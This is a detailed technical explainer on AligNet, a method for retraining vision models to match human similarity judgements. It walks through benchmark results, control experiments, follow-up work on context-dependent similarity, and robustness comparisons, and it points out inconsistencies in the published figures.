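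Muttenthaler and colleagues published the method in *Nature* on 12 November 2025. They released the training code, the retrained models, the AligNet data, the human judgements in Levels, and the code for analysing those judgements. Other researchers can therefore test the retrained models without repeating the training, or use the same procedure with a different teacher. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest the largest SigLIP 2 model, which may be a stronger teacher than the one they used.

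## Do the retrained models judge as people do?

AligNet brings the judgements of all seven student models much closer to people's when comparing very different things. The gains are smaller when the images show similar things, and none of the retrained models can adjust its similarity judgements to the context, as people do.

### Scores before and after retraining

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the students on five sets of human judgements: THINGS, Levels, the two arrangement datasets from Radoslaw Cichy and colleagues (118 images) and Marcie King and colleagues (144 images), and the ratings from Joshua Peterson and colleagues. The table shows four of the seven students before and after retraining. Percentages are odd-one-out accuracies, and the other figures are rank correlations with the human similarities.

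| Test | ViT-L | DINO ViT-B | DINOv2 ViT-B | SigLIP ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS | 34.84% → 60.75% | 46.75% → 60.56% | 51.24% → 62.13% | 43.20% → 62.54% |
| Arrangements (Cichy) | 0.041 → 0.751 | 0.312 → 0.751 | 0.492 → 0.743 | 0.277 → 0.751 |
| Arrangements (King) | 0.095 → 0.664 | 0.286 → 0.656 | 0.464 → 0.661 | 0.332 → 0.659 |
| Ratings, varied objects | 0.118 → 0.704 | 0.299 → 0.696 | 0.479 → 0.699 | 0.386 → 0.707 |
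| Ratings, single categories | 0.221 → 0.447 | 0.474 → 0.475 | 0.462 → 0.524 | 0.329 → 0.484 |
| Levels, coarse-grained | 35.45% → 68.60% | 52.44% → 65.70% | 57.38% → 68.56% | 46.88% → 68.47% |
| Levels, fine-grained | 40.75% → 59.51% | 62.92% → 62.92% | 57.72% → 62.24% | 53.44% → 60.94% |
| Levels, class-boundary | 93.67% → 94.24% | 90.09% → 94.03% | 89.74% → 93.45% | 81.96% → 93.75% |

THINGS is the least independent of these tests, because the researchers had fitted the teacher to people's choices in that dataset. The other four datasets come from different participants, and three of them use different tasks, so results on them are better evidence that the students learned something general about how people judge similarity.

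Retraining also removed most of the differences between the models. On Cichy's images, the seven students' correlations ranged from 0.041 to 0.492 before retraining and from 0.739 to 0.751 afterwards. The size of a model's improvement therefore mostly reflects how low its correlation was to begin with. In the published article, Muttenthaler and colleagues report that correlations on the arrangement tasks rose by up to about 14 times. ViT-B's correlation on King's images rose by about that much, from 0.046 to 0.660. DINOv2 reached almost the same correlation, 0.661, but it started at 0.464, so it improved by a factor of only 1.4.

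The students have similar scores because they all learned to reproduce the same teacher's similarities. On the arrangement datasets, however, all seven score slightly higher than the teacher, which scores 0.723 and 0.638. They may benefit from combining the teacher's similarities with what they had already learned. But a student can agree with people without earlier learning. The ViT-B that started from random weights and trained only on AligNet matched human choices on THINGS almost as often as the other students.

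The researchers fine-tuned DINO and SigLIP ViT-B directly on the human choices in the THINGS triplets. They tried many settings, but the resulting models matched people on THINGS less often than the AligNet versions did. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, which persisted even when they strongly penalised changes to the weights.

For some students, a linear map matched people's broad judgements about as well as retraining the whole network. With only a map, SigLIP ViT-B came within about one percentage point of its AligNet scores on THINGS and on coarse-grained triplets, and its correlation on Cichy's images was 0.735. CapPa did slightly better on coarse-grained triplets with a map than with AligNet (66.73% against 66.06%). ViT-L, trained only on ImageNet, reached just 41.84% on those triplets with a map, compared with 68.60% after retraining. This supports the earlier explanation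 that a map can't help much when the vectors lack the concepts people use.

Retraining beats a linear map more consistently on fine-grained triplets, where AligNet scored higher than the map for all seven students. The map lowered the scores of five of them, by eight points for ViT-S.

### Broad and narrow comparisons

On coarse-grained triplets, the retrained models score between 65.70% (DINO) and 68.60% (ViT-L). Even the lowest of these scores is eight points above the best unmodified model. All seven students exceed the noise ceiling of 61.92%, which is possible because the researchers compared models with the majority answer. (The main text of the published article attributes the 65.70% to ViT-B and gives 68.56%, DINOv2's score, as the highest. The supplementary table has 67.72% for ViT-B.)

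Before retraining, the larger an ImageNet classifier was, the less it agreed with people on coarse-grained triplets. After retraining, agreement increased with size, from 67.09% for ViT-S, the smallest, to 67.72% for ViT-B and 68.60% for ViT-L, the largest. The larger networks evidently had the capacity to represent these relations, but training on ImageNet labels hadn't led them to do so.

Fine-grained scores rose less, to between 58.93% and 62.92%, and all stayed below the noise ceiling of 65.92%. DINO already had the highest score, 62.92%, and retraining did not change it. The other six students gained between about 5 and 19 points, and ViT-L gained the most.

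Any gain here is surprising, since the human choices behind AligNet mostly concern broad distinctions. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that the students benefit from combining people's broad distinctions with the narrow ones the teacher had already learned. The narrow distinctions could account for much of the improvement, because the teacher did better on these triplets than most of the students even before the researchers fitted it to human choices.

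Within single categories, agreement with human ratings rose for animals and automobiles, but the researchers found no clear difference for fruits, furniture and vegetables. They suspect that THINGS contains more concepts related to animals and automobiles. If so, the benefit of AligNet within a category depends on how well the original human data covered it.

Most models had little room to improve on class-boundary triplets, and all seven students now score between 93.09% and 94.24%. CapPa gained the most, rising from 70.37% to 93.09%. ViT-L rose from 93.67% to 94.24%, according to the supplement. The main text gives its new score as 93.24%, but this must be an error, because it would be a decrease and the main text also reports a relative improvement of 0.62%.

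### Uncertainty and response times

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested whether retraining brought the models' uncertainty, measured by entropy, closer to people's response times.

Muttenthaler and colleagues report the retrained models' correlations inconsistently. In the main text, they give a range of 0.479 to 0.506 for coarse-grained triplets. In the supplement, they describe the coarse-grained correlations as close to 0.4 and the class-boundary ones as close to 0.5. The main-text range fits the class-boundary description better, so they may have assigned it to the wrong type of triplet.

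Even 0.4 would be a large improvement, because the unmodified models' coarse-grained correlations ranged from −0.014 to 0.184. The correlations also rose for every model on fine-grained and class-boundary triplets. The students were trained on the teacher's probabilities, never on response times, so the agreement extends to a kind of human behaviour they were not trained on.

A correlation of 0.4 is about as strong as the correlation between people's own disagreement and their response times. The researchers measured disagreement by how evenly the five answers to each triplet were split. Its correlation with response times was 0.325 for coarse-grained triplets, 0.364 for fine-grained ones and 0.443 for class-boundary ones.

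This doesn't mean that the models are better than people at identifying difficult triplets. Five answers give only a rough measure of disagreement, because they can split in just five ways, from unanimity to two, two and one. A model's entropy can take any value between zero and its maximum, so it can differ between triplets on which the five people split in the same way. Response times are also an imperfect measure of uncertainty. For example, a participant may be slow because an object is hard to recognise, even if the choice is then easy.

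### How the arrangement of images changed

To see how retraining produced these scores, Muttenthaler and colleagues measured how the distances between pairs of ImageNet photographs changed. They used WordNet's categories to sort the pairs by how closely the two objects were related.

Retraining tends to increase the scale of a model's vectors, so the raw distance between two images can grow even when they have become more similar relative to other pairs. The researchers therefore expressed each pair's change in distance relative to the changes for other pairs, in standard deviations. In the table, a negative number means the images moved closer together relative to other pairs. The figures are averages estimated by a regression that accounts for the same categories appearing in several pairs.

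| Relation between the two images | ViT-B | DINO ViT-B | SigLIP ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same subordinate category | −1.73 | −2.19 | −2.25 |
| Same basic category | −1.51 | −1.89 | −1.99 |
| Same superordinate category | −0.75 | −0.43 | −0.62 |
| Different superordinate categories | +0.40 | +0.41 | +0.47 |

Retraining moved images closer together the more closely related they were, and moved images from different superordinate categories apart. In ViT-B, lizards are now near other animals instead of plants and fruits. DINOv2 changed in the same way, but less, perhaps because it already matched people's broad judgements better.

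The pattern shows that retraining worked as intended. But it isn't independent evidence that the models have become human-like, because training on AligNet's cluster-based triplets directly encouraged them to place related images closer together. The tests in which people made the judgements provide stronger evidence.

The reorganisation was clearest for categories that matter to people. The models' representations of animals became more similar to one another, as did those of foods, while the similarity between the two groups fell. Living things also moved closer together, non-living things did so to a lesser extent, and the two groups moved apart. The researchers then found the directions along which the representations of 85,000 ImageNet images varied most. After retraining, the first few directions accounted for more of the total variation, and the first two separated animals and food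 from artefacts such as furniture, clothing and musical instruments.

In ViT-B, the changes are in the same direction throughout the network but are larger in later layers. This makes sense because the training objective compares only the vectors from the end of the network. The pattern leaves open whether retraining affected how the models process small visual details, which earlier layers mainly handle.

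Muttenthaler and colleagues checked this with BAPPS (Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity), a collection of human judgements about small, distorted patches of images. They tested the first five layers of five student models on six kinds of distortion or image processing. No score changed by more than two points. Three models improved slightly overall, DINOv2 showed no significant change, and DINO became slightly worse on one half of the test and slightly better on the other.

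Retraining therefore had little effect on the early layers' agreement with people. The test doesn't show how the final vectors handle such details, although AligNet changes those vectors most and people usually reuse them for other tasks.

### A human check on the disagreements

The researchers chose the images in the benchmarks above without looking at the models' answers. In a further experiment, they asked people about the images on which two versions of ViT-B disagreed most. One version was trained on AligNet and the other on UnAligNet, the control dataset whose teacher had not learned from human judgements.

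In each ImageNet category, the researchers looked for the pair of images whose similarity the AligNet version rated furthest above the control's rating, and the pair it rated furthest below. They kept 200 pairs, the 100 with the largest differences in each direction. They then asked 49 people to ignore superficial visual features and rate, from 1 to 5, how similar in meaning the two images in each pair were.

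Every participant gave higher average ratings to the pairs that the AligNet version treated as more similar. Across the 200 pairs, the correlation between human ratings and model similarity was 0.641 for the AligNet version. For the control it was −0.122, which is not significantly different from zero.

The AligNet version represented some pairs of images as similar, such as two photographs of golf carts or two of red pandas, while the control seemed to separate them by colour, pixelation or style. A person told to rate meaning would ignore such differences, so the AligNet version seems closer to human judgement on these pairs.

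However, these instructions favoured the AligNet version. In Levels, participants could base their choices on appearance as well as meaning, and a person sorting photographs by style might prefer the control's similarities. The correlations also describe only the most extreme disagreements, so they don't show how much the two versions differ on ordinary images. The experiment is best read as evidence that training on human judgements made ViT-B's similarities depend more on what the images show and less on how they look, even among images of the same kind of object.

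### Similarity depends on context

All these tests assume that two images have one correct similarity, whatever the context. Muttenthaler and colleagues list the lack of context as a limitation of their models, and Born and colleagues have since tried to add context. Their April 2026 method uses an extra picture, the context image, to change how a model compares the three images in a triplet.

The method begins with the vector that an existing model computes for each image. A linear map with constants, the same for every context, transforms the vector, and the method then scales it to a length of 1. Call the result x̃. The similarity of images i and j in context c is

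s(i, j | c) = x̃ᵢᵀ A_c x̃ⱼ

where A_c is a square matrix that depends on the context image. If A_c were the identity matrix, this would be the ordinary cosine similarity of the transformed vectors. Other matrices give some directions in the space more weight than others.

For vectors of 768 numbers, A_c has almost 590,000 entries, too many to predict separately for every context. Born and colleagues therefore build it from a smaller matrix B_c, with A_c = B_cᵀB_c. B_c has 16 or 32 rows, and a single neural network layer computes it from the context image's vector. Using A_c is equivalent to reducing each image's vector to 16 or 32 numbers chosen to suit the context, then taking the dot product.

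This can change the answer in the dog, canoe and horse-drawn cart example. Suppose, for simplicity, that the transformed vectors have only two numbers, one for animals and one for vehicles. The dog is (1, 0), the canoe is (0, 1), and the cart, whose picture includes a horse, is (0.6, 0.8). With a deer as context, the matrix might double the weight of the animal dimension and halve that of the vehicle dimension.

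| Pair | Without context | With a deer as context |
|---|---|---|
| dog and cart | 0.6 | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 |
| canoe and cart | 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| dog and canoe | 0 | 0 |

Without context, the canoe and the cart are the closest pair, so the dog is the odd one out. With the deer as context, the dog and the cart are the closest pair, so the canoe is the odd one out.

Born and colleagues fitted the method to human choices, with penalties that kept both the linear map and A_c close to the identity matrix. They applied it to original and AligNet versions of three models without changing the models' weights. The table shows how often each version picked the same odd one out as people. "Fixed transformation" means they fitted the linear map without the context matrix.

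| Model | Unchanged | Fixed transformation | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, original | 0.536 | 0.590 | 0.657 |
| DINOv2, AligNet | 0.577 | 0.598 | 0.687 |
| SigLIP, original | 0.471 | 0.582 | 0.682 |
| SigLIP, AligNet | 0.571 | 0.595 | 0.685 |
| ViT, original | 0.386 | 0.460 | 0.539 |
| ViT, AligNet | 0.579 | 0.585 | 0.672 |

AligNet helps on this task even without context, especially for the ViT classifier, whose accuracy rises from 0.386 to 0.579. But the aligned models gain little from another fixed transformation, even one fitted to this task. Such a transformation gains aligned DINOv2 about two points, while adding context brings a further nine. A better fixed arrangement of the images would probably not close this gap, because the models can't rearrange the images to suit the context.

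The way the researchers built the triplets probably exaggerates the importance of context, though. The human choices come from a dataset by Brett Roads and Bradley Love, whose participants saw a central image surrounded by eight others and selected the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues took the two selected images, added one the person had not selected, and treated it as the odd one out, with the central image as the context. In the canoe example, someone judged the dog and the cart to be more like the deer than the canoe was, without being asked to pick an odd one out.

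A model with access to the context image could therefore do well simply by rejecting the image least like it, which in the example is also the canoe. The context matrix can implement this rule, while a model without context has no information about what the participants were comparing the images with. Born and colleagues acknowledge that their reconstruction assumes the two selected images are more similar to each other than to the rest, which the original task didn't require, and that it may introduce regularities of its own. Their results show that the context image contains useful information about people's choices, but not how much context would matter in an ordinary odd-one-out task.

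### Similarity in a named respect

People can also judge similarity in whichever respect they are asked about. For example, two statues of cows may have the same pose but different colours. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues collected about a million human judgements of this kind for *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (July 2026). Participants saw three images and picked the odd one out in a named respect, such as colour, pose or background.

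The researchers used text-to-image models to generate triplets whose images differed in several aspects at once. A language model proposed the aspects, and a model that handles both images and text revised the list. Five people then judged each combination of triplet and aspect, and could answer "can't tell". If three or more did, the researchers dropped the combination. This left about 257,000 combinations for roughly 24,000 triplets.

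Measures that give each pair of images a single similarity score did poorly. DreamSim, trained on human judgements of overall similarity, agreed with people 50.5% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the existing models that Wang and colleagues tested, agreeing with people 58.4% of the time. It was shown two images at a time, was told in which respect to compare them, and rated their similarity from 0 to 10. Being able to follow an instruction about what to compare was therefore not enough to match people's answers.

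Wang and colleagues then trained TPIPS (Text-Prompted Image Perceptual Similarity) on their data, starting from Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a model that turns images and text into vectors. In one version, each image's vector also depends on the text, so the same picture has one vector for colour and another for pose. Another version, which processes both images and the text together from the start, agreed with people slightly more often. Training moves the model's probabilities for each triplet towards the human votes, as in the THINGS experiments.

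Two people chosen at random agree on 67.5% of these judgements, which is 9.1 points above Gemini's score. TPIPS reduced the gap to 2.8 points. But a model could score higher than 67.5%, for much the same reason that models can exceed the ceiling on Levels. If five people split three, one and one, human agreement works out at 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 44%, while a model that picks the most common answer agrees with 60% of them. TPIPS could therefore still be well short of the best achievable score.

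TPIPS also did better than existing models on a second set of images, produced by 17 image-processing and image-generation systems absent from its training data. People chose which of two images was more like a reference image in the named respect. The gap to human agreement fell from 15.8 points to 10.0, so the improvement only partly carried over to these images.

Even when the instructions specify which property to compare, TPIPS's similarity scores still partly depend on what the objects are. When the reference picture showed two ducks and the instruction was to compare the number of objects, other pairs of ducks got higher scores than pairs of other things, but a picture with a different number of ducks got a much lower score.

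## Do human-aligned models learn from fewer examples and cope better with unfamiliar images?

Closer agreement with people doesn't always make a model more useful. The naive transform, for example, raised CLIP's agreement with people but made it a worse few-shot classifier. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore tested the AligNet models on standard machine-learning tasks. Retraining improved accuracy on most of them, but the gains varied widely. Some strong models became slightly worse on some tests.

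Earlier evidence gave some reason to expect a benefit. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) compared 491 existing vision models with more than 425,000 judgements from about 1,200 people. Models that agreed more with people coped better with natural photographs that tend to fool models and with images unlike their training data, even after correcting for their accuracy on the images they had trained on. However, models with either high or low agreement learned better from few examples than those in between. The models also differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that agreement with people caused the better results.

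Testing the same model before and after retraining is more direct. In each of the AligNet tests below, the researchers froze the original and retrained networks and trained a linear probe on each one's vectors. Any difference in accuracy therefore comes from the vectors.

### Learning from one example

In the one-shot test, the probe trains on a single labelled photograph of each class and then classifies the whole test set. The test images are ordinary, but the task is difficult because one photograph shows only one pose, one background and one kind of light.

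Suppose a model has only one labelled photograph of a beagle, on grass, and one of a poodle, in snow. If the model's vectors depend heavily on the background, a new photograph of a beagle in snow may be closer to the poodle and be mislabelled. AligNet moved photographs of the same kind of thing closer together relative to other pairs, which should make this mistake less common.

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested models on ten datasets, covering everyday objects, scenes, textures and land use as well as fine distinctions such as bird species. Accuracy rose in 32 of the 40 model-dataset pairs. The largest gain they highlight is for DINOv2 on Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, where accuracy rose by a factor of 2.7. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, DINOv2 must have started below about 37%.

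Like the gains on fine-grained triplets, this probably comes from what the teacher had already learned as SigLIP, because people's choices in THINGS rarely involve two dogs.

The published error bars understate the uncertainty in one-shot results. For an accuracy p measured on n test images, the researchers calculated the 95% margin as 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With the 1,050 test images of the land-use dataset and an accuracy of 50%, this gives about 3 percentage points either way. The formula accounts for chance in the selection of test images but not in the selection of the single training photograph for each class, and an unusual photograph could change the result considerably.

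One-shot accuracy on ImageNet needs careful interpretation because AligNet's photographs come from ImageNet. A model such as SigLIP might improve just by seeing more of them. But ViT-B and DINO, which had already trained on ImageNet, also improved. The researchers take this as evidence that the teacher's labels helped, not just the photographs. For ViT-B, the test involves no new classes, since its original training used the same 1,000 labels.

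AligNet also can't replace earlier training. The ViT-B trained from random weights on AligNet alone reached about 27% in the one-shot ImageNet test, compared with about 56% for SigLIP ViT-B, which is the same size.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also mention benefits from combining AligNet with other few-shot methods, but their supplement describes no such experiment. Instead, they predict that AligNet would improve Tip-Adapter, because gLocal improved it for several CLIP models and AligNet matches human judgements better than a linear map does.

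### New members of familiar categories

BREEDS is a group of four datasets that test whether a classifier can recognise subtypes of a category that were missing from its training examples. For the category "dog", the probe might train on Dalmatians and schnauzers, and the model counts as robust if the probe then recognises poodles and German shepherds as dogs. gLocal helped most on Entity-13 and Entity-30, which use broad categories. The other two datasets, Living-17 and Nonliving-26, use narrower ones.

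AligNet improved all seven main students on all four datasets. Models with lower original accuracy gained more. The randomly initialised ViT-B had by far the lowest accuracy before training. After training on AligNet, it did about as well as the pretrained students on the two Entity datasets and slightly worse on the other two. SigLIP-So400m, the teacher, was originally the most accurate model and gained the least, but still improved on all four datasets.

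The gains on BREEDS are unsurprising, because AligNet trains a model to place different members of a broad category near one another. If poodles and Dalmatians have similar vectors, a probe that has learned to classify Dalmatians as dogs will probably classify poodles as dogs too. The success of the randomly initialised model supports this explanation, because that model had learned only AligNet's similarities.

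Although the probe has not been trained on poodles, the network has, because BREEDS uses ImageNet's classes and AligNet uses photographs from all of them. The network may also have seen the test photographs. Muttenthaler and colleagues calculate their error bars using a size of 167,592 photographs for Entity-13. ImageNet's validation set has only 50,000, so most of these photographs almost certainly come from its training set, which AligNet also uses. Each training photograph appears in about 23 AligNet triplets on average, so the students had probably seen nearly all the training photographs.

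The students never saw the BREEDS labels, but they had already learned from the teacher's similarities which photographs belong together. This matters less for the ImageNet classifiers, because their original versions had trained on the same photographs. Familiarity with the photographs may explain part of the gain for a model such as SigLIP. BREEDS therefore shows that a classifier can extend a category to kinds of thing it was not trained on, but not that the network can handle animals it has never seen.

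### Difficult, damaged and drawn images

The researchers also trained the probe on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested it on several ImageNet variants, which have the same classes but are difficult for different reasons. The table shows the average change in accuracy across the models, in percentage points.

| Test set | What it contains | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-ReaL | Original test photographs with corrected labels | +1.5 |
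| ImageNet-V2 | Newly collected photographs of the same classes | No separate figure |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that models tend to misclassify | +5.6 |
| ImageNet-C | Photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects or digital damage | +1.8 |
| ImageNet-R | Art, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions | +1.4 |
| All test sets | | +2.6 |

ImageNet-ReaL measures accuracy more reliably than the original labels do, so it hardly tests robustness. ImageNet-V2 tests whether a model still works on a new sample of photographs. The other three each contain images that are difficult for a different reason, and a model can handle one of these difficulties but not the others.

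The "natural adversarial examples" in ImageNet-A are real photographs, not altered by an attacker, that were selected because ResNet-50 had trouble classifying them. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, found that a standard ResNet-50 classifies only 0.1% of them correctly. The photographs also contain few incidental cues to the right answer, such as a background that usually accompanies the object.

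In the main comparison, every model improved on ImageNet-A, by up to 9.5 points, and CapPa's accuracy rose by a factor of 1.6. These are the clearest gains on any of the variants, but the retrained ViT-B still classified only 15.2% of the photographs correctly.

Muttenthaler and colleagues describe the overall average gain of 2.6 points as large for datasets of this kind. However, much of it comes from ImageNet-A, without which the average gain would be about two points.

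The averages also hide some losses. The SigLIP models became slightly less accurate on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. The researchers explain that AligNet teaches clearer concepts, which don't help with damaged images or artistic styles. If a model can't detect a dog through heavy noise, having learned that dogs are like other animals won't help it. The training images may also have contributed to the loss on ImageNet-R. SigLIP was trained on a wide range of web images, while AligNet retrains it on ImageNet, which may make it slightly worse at recognising drawings and sculptures.

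These losses contradict the Max Planck Society's press release *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025), which claims that the retrained models show "no loss in performance". It also reports relative improvements of 25% to 150% across various tasks. Relative figures make gains from a low starting point look large. A rise of ten percentage points is a 100% improvement from a starting point of 10%, but only a 12.5% improvement from 80%.

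### Do stronger models gain less?

If AligNet mainly helps weak models, it will become less useful as vision models improve. Results from three models trained on images and text suggest this may be happening. CLIP, the oldest, generally gained more than SigLIP, though it remained less accurate. SigLIP 2, released in 2025, started more accurate than SigLIP and gained less. It still improved on most of the few-shot and BREEDS tests, but on the ImageNet variants the effect was negligible or negative.

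The gains may be small because accurate models have less room to improve, or because SigLIP 2 has less to learn from this teacher, which is a version of the older SigLIP. We can't tell whether the method or the teacher limits the gains until someone tries the SigLIP 2 teacher that Muttenthaler and colleagues propose.

Larger ImageNet classifiers gained more than smaller ones. With ten labelled examples per class, average accuracy rose by 2.4 points for ViT-S, 6.3 for ViT-B and 8.3 for ViT-L. However, before retraining, ViT-L was the least accurate of the three on all four BREEDS datasets and ViT-S the most accurate, so at least on those tests the weakest model again gained the most.

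Retraining reversed the order on BREEDS, making ViT-L the most accurate and ViT-S the least. If AligNet had only helped the weaker models catch up, the three would have ended up about equal, so weakness alone doesn't explain the result. The researchers suggest that larger networks can absorb the additional information more easily.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when the extra information came from more training data. They compared Vision Transformers trained only on the usual ImageNet with versions pretrained on the much larger ImageNet-21K. The table shows the models' average scores over ten ImageNet test sets, alongside AligNet's ten-shot gains.

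| Model | Average gain from AligNet (ten-shot) | Robustness score, ImageNet only | Robustness score, with ImageNet-21K |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 2.4 points | 34.0 | 44.6 |
| ViT-B | 6.3 points | 35.8 | 51.9 |
| ViT-L | 8.3 points | 35.4 | 57.4 |

Model size made almost no difference to robustness when training used ImageNet alone, but with ImageNet-21K, ViT-S gained about 11 points and ViT-L gained 22. Large networks trained on ImageNet alone seem to have unused capacity, which either AligNet or a larger dataset can put to use. The size effect may therefore not extend to large models already trained on broad data. The teacher, which is larger than ViT-L and learned from a huge web collection, gained the least on BREEDS.

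The rule that weaker models gain more also has an exception. On the ImageNet variants, the models originally trained on ImageNet improved the least, even though they include the weak ViT classifiers. These models had already learned from the photographs that AligNet uses, which may have been partly new to the others. A model's gain therefore depends on what it has already learned as well as on its accuracy.

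### Comparison with other ways of making models robust

In the published article, Muttenthaler and colleagues claim that AligNet improves robustness about as much as state-of-the-art methods designed for that purpose. Their evidence is a supplementary table that compares two retrained models with results from Liu and colleagues. The table below gives the main scores and adds a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which Liu and colleagues tested but the supplement leaves out.

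| ViT-B version | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 61.6% | 11.3% | 32.8% |
| Adversarial training | 60.4% | 8.8% | 50.7% |
| Masked autoencoder | 73.1% | 37.4% | 49.8% |
| CLIP | 61.9% | 50.0% | 77.7% |
| ImageNet-21K pretraining | 73.9% | 44.5% | 56.8% |
| Classifier with AligNet | 65.4% | 15.2% | 40.2% |
| SigLIP with AligNet | 73.3% | 37.0% | 81.4% |

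Adversarial training, the main method in the comparison, trains a classifier on images altered to fool it. It is meant to defend against attackers, not to help with difficult natural photographs. On ImageNet-A it scores below the ordinary classifier, so beating it there is not much of an achievement. On ImageNet-R, where adversarial training does help, it scores about ten points higher than the classifier retrained with AligNet.

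CLIP and the masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, are general ways of pretraining a network. Both score far higher on ImageNet-A than the classifier with AligNet does, and so does the network pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Better pretraining evidently improves an ImageNet classifier's robustness much more than AligNet does.

SigLIP with AligNet has the highest ImageNet-R score in the supplement's table, 81.4%, but this is apparently due to SigLIP's original training. The researchers report that the SigLIP models became slightly worse on ImageNet-R with AligNet. The table has no row for SigLIP without AligNet, so it doesn't show how large the effect was.

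The ImageNet-C scores are not comparable, because the supplement's table seems to mix two measures. Liu and colleagues use a score based on AlexNet, an early convolutional network. They divide a model's error rate by AlexNet's for each of 15 types of corruption, average the results and subtract that average from 1. They give the ordinary ViT-B a score of 34.3%, which means its error rate is on average 65.7% of AlexNet's. If AlexNet misclassified 80% of the images for every type of corruption, ViT-B would misclassify about 53% (0.657 × 80%), so its accuracy would be about 47%, not 34.3%.

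The AligNet models score 72.3% and 74.8% on ImageNet-C, and these figures appear to be ordinary accuracies. The researchers tested models before and after retraining and found an average gain of only 1.8 points. Comparing 72.3% directly with 34.3% would wrongly suggest that AligNet improved the classifier by 38 points.

The severity of the corruption may also differ. ImageNet-C has five levels, and Liu and colleagues average over all of them. The retrained classifier scores 72.3%, only 5.3 points below its 77.6% accuracy on undamaged ImageNet photographs. That would be a remarkably small drop if the test included the most severe levels.

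Even on the other test sets, the baselines come from different networks. The retrained classifier scores 7.4 points higher on ImageNet-R than the ordinary ViT-B from Liu and colleagues, but some of that difference may have existed before retraining. Tests of the same model before and after retraining are safer evidence, and they indicate that AligNet usually improves accuracy on unfamiliar images, most clearly on difficult natural photographs. There is no good evidence that it matches the best methods for making models robust.

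### Independent tests and deliberate attacks

No independent replication of these results seems to have appeared by October 2026, although the code and models are public. Mahner and colleagues examined which dimensions the retrained models share with other models, and Born and colleagues added context to the retrained models' similarity judgements. Neither study repeated the tests of few-shot learning or robustness.

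Published studies also do not seem to have tested the AligNet models against deliberate attacks. In a typical attack, someone alters an image in ways a person would hardly notice, choosing the changes to cause as large an error as possible. Liu and colleagues, for example, trained networks to withstand changes of up to 4/255 of the full brightness range in each pixel. The photographs in ImageNet-A contain no such changes, so AligNet's gains on them are not evidence that it protects against attacks.

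Liu and colleagues found that adversarial training made networks much more resistant to attacks and more reliant on shape, which is closer to how people recognise objects. For ViT-B, it also improved accuracy on artistic renditions and sketches, where an object keeps its shape but loses its usual texture. But accuracy fell on ImageNet-A and on photographs of objects from unusual viewpoints, so resistance to attacks does not guarantee robustness to unfamiliar images. AligNet had its largest effect on ImageNet-A and did little for renditions on average. Teaching a model to relate concepts more as people do and teaching it to use shape more as people do therefore seem to help with different images.

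## How much of the gain comes from the human judgements?

Google DeepMind (2025) claimed in its announcement of AligNet that addressing the differences between models and people makes the models more robust and better at generalising. Comparing a model before and after retraining can't establish this, because AligNet changes several things at once. Besides human judgements, the student model receives similarities from a strong teacher model, triplets chosen to be informative, and extra training on ImageNet photographs. Any of these could make it more accurate. Muttenthaler and colleagues ran several controls that separate some of these causes, but not all.

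### The same teacher without the human choices

The most informative control is UnAligNet. The researchers took SigLIP-So400m without the linear map fitted to human choices, clustered its vectors, and used it to label triplets from those clusters. They retrained the students on these labels. An UnAligNet student therefore learns from the same network and collection of photographs as an AligNet student, but gets no information from THINGS. The difference between the two students measures what the human choices add, through both the labels and the clusters.

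The table shows agreement with people on the coarse-grained triplets in Levels.

| Student | Unmodified | Unaligned teacher | Aligned teacher | Points added by the human choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 40.08% | 58.82% | 67.09% | 8.3 |
| ViT-B | 36.10% | 56.15% | 67.72% | 11.6 |
| ViT-L | 35.45% | 57.75% | 68.60% | 10.9 |
| CapPa ViT-B | 42.99% | 53.55% | 66.06% | 12.5 |
| DINO ViT-B | 52.44% | 55.86% | 65.70% | 9.8 |
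| DINOv2 ViT-B | 57.38% | 49.37% | 68.56% | 19.2 |
| SigLIP ViT-B | 46.88% | 51.72% | 68.47% | 16.8 |

The human choices raised every student's score by 8 to 19 points. For the three ImageNet classifiers, though, about two thirds of the total gain came from learning the similarities of the unaligned teacher, which was not fitted to human judgements. That teacher scores 50.24% on these triplets, well above the classifiers' original scores, so they could improve by learning from it. DINOv2 already scored higher than the unaligned teacher, and learning from it lowered DINOv2's score, so all of DINOv2's improvement depends on the human choices.

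Fitting a linear map directly to a student's vectors also tests the human choices without a teacher. For ViT-B, such a map adds 4.9 points, the unaligned teacher adds 20.1, and full AligNet training adds 31.6. The two separate gains total only 25 points, so almost 7 points appear only when the human choices and the teacher are combined. For SigLIP ViT-B, the map alone adds 21.3 points, the unaligned teacher 4.8, and AligNet 21.6. The human data therefore don't account for a fixed share of the gain. They produce nearly all of it when the student's vectors already contain the relevant concepts, but otherwise the teacher is needed too.

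Other tests of broad similarity show the same pattern. On the 118 images that people arranged on a screen, students of the unaligned teacher had correlations of 0.366 to 0.540 with human similarities, compared with 0.739 to 0.751 for students of the aligned teacher. These judgements are independent of THINGS, so the difference isn't just a better fit to one dataset.

On narrower distinctions, most of the gain comes from the teacher itself rather than the human judgements. ViT-B's score on fine-grained triplets rose from 46.04% to 57.04% with the unaligned teacher and to 60.02% with the aligned one, so 11 of the 14 points came without human choices. ViT-S gained almost nothing from the human choices (58.80% against 58.93%). Similarly, about 20 of the 23 points CapPa gained on class-boundary triplets came from the unaligned teacher. This pattern would be expected if the human data mostly contain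 broad comparisons.

The human choices also affected the students' uncertainty. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that the students' entropy correlated more closely with people's response times when the teacher was aligned, for every student and every kind of triplet. The unaligned teacher lowered this correlation for DINOv2 on all three kinds of triplet.

### What happened within categories

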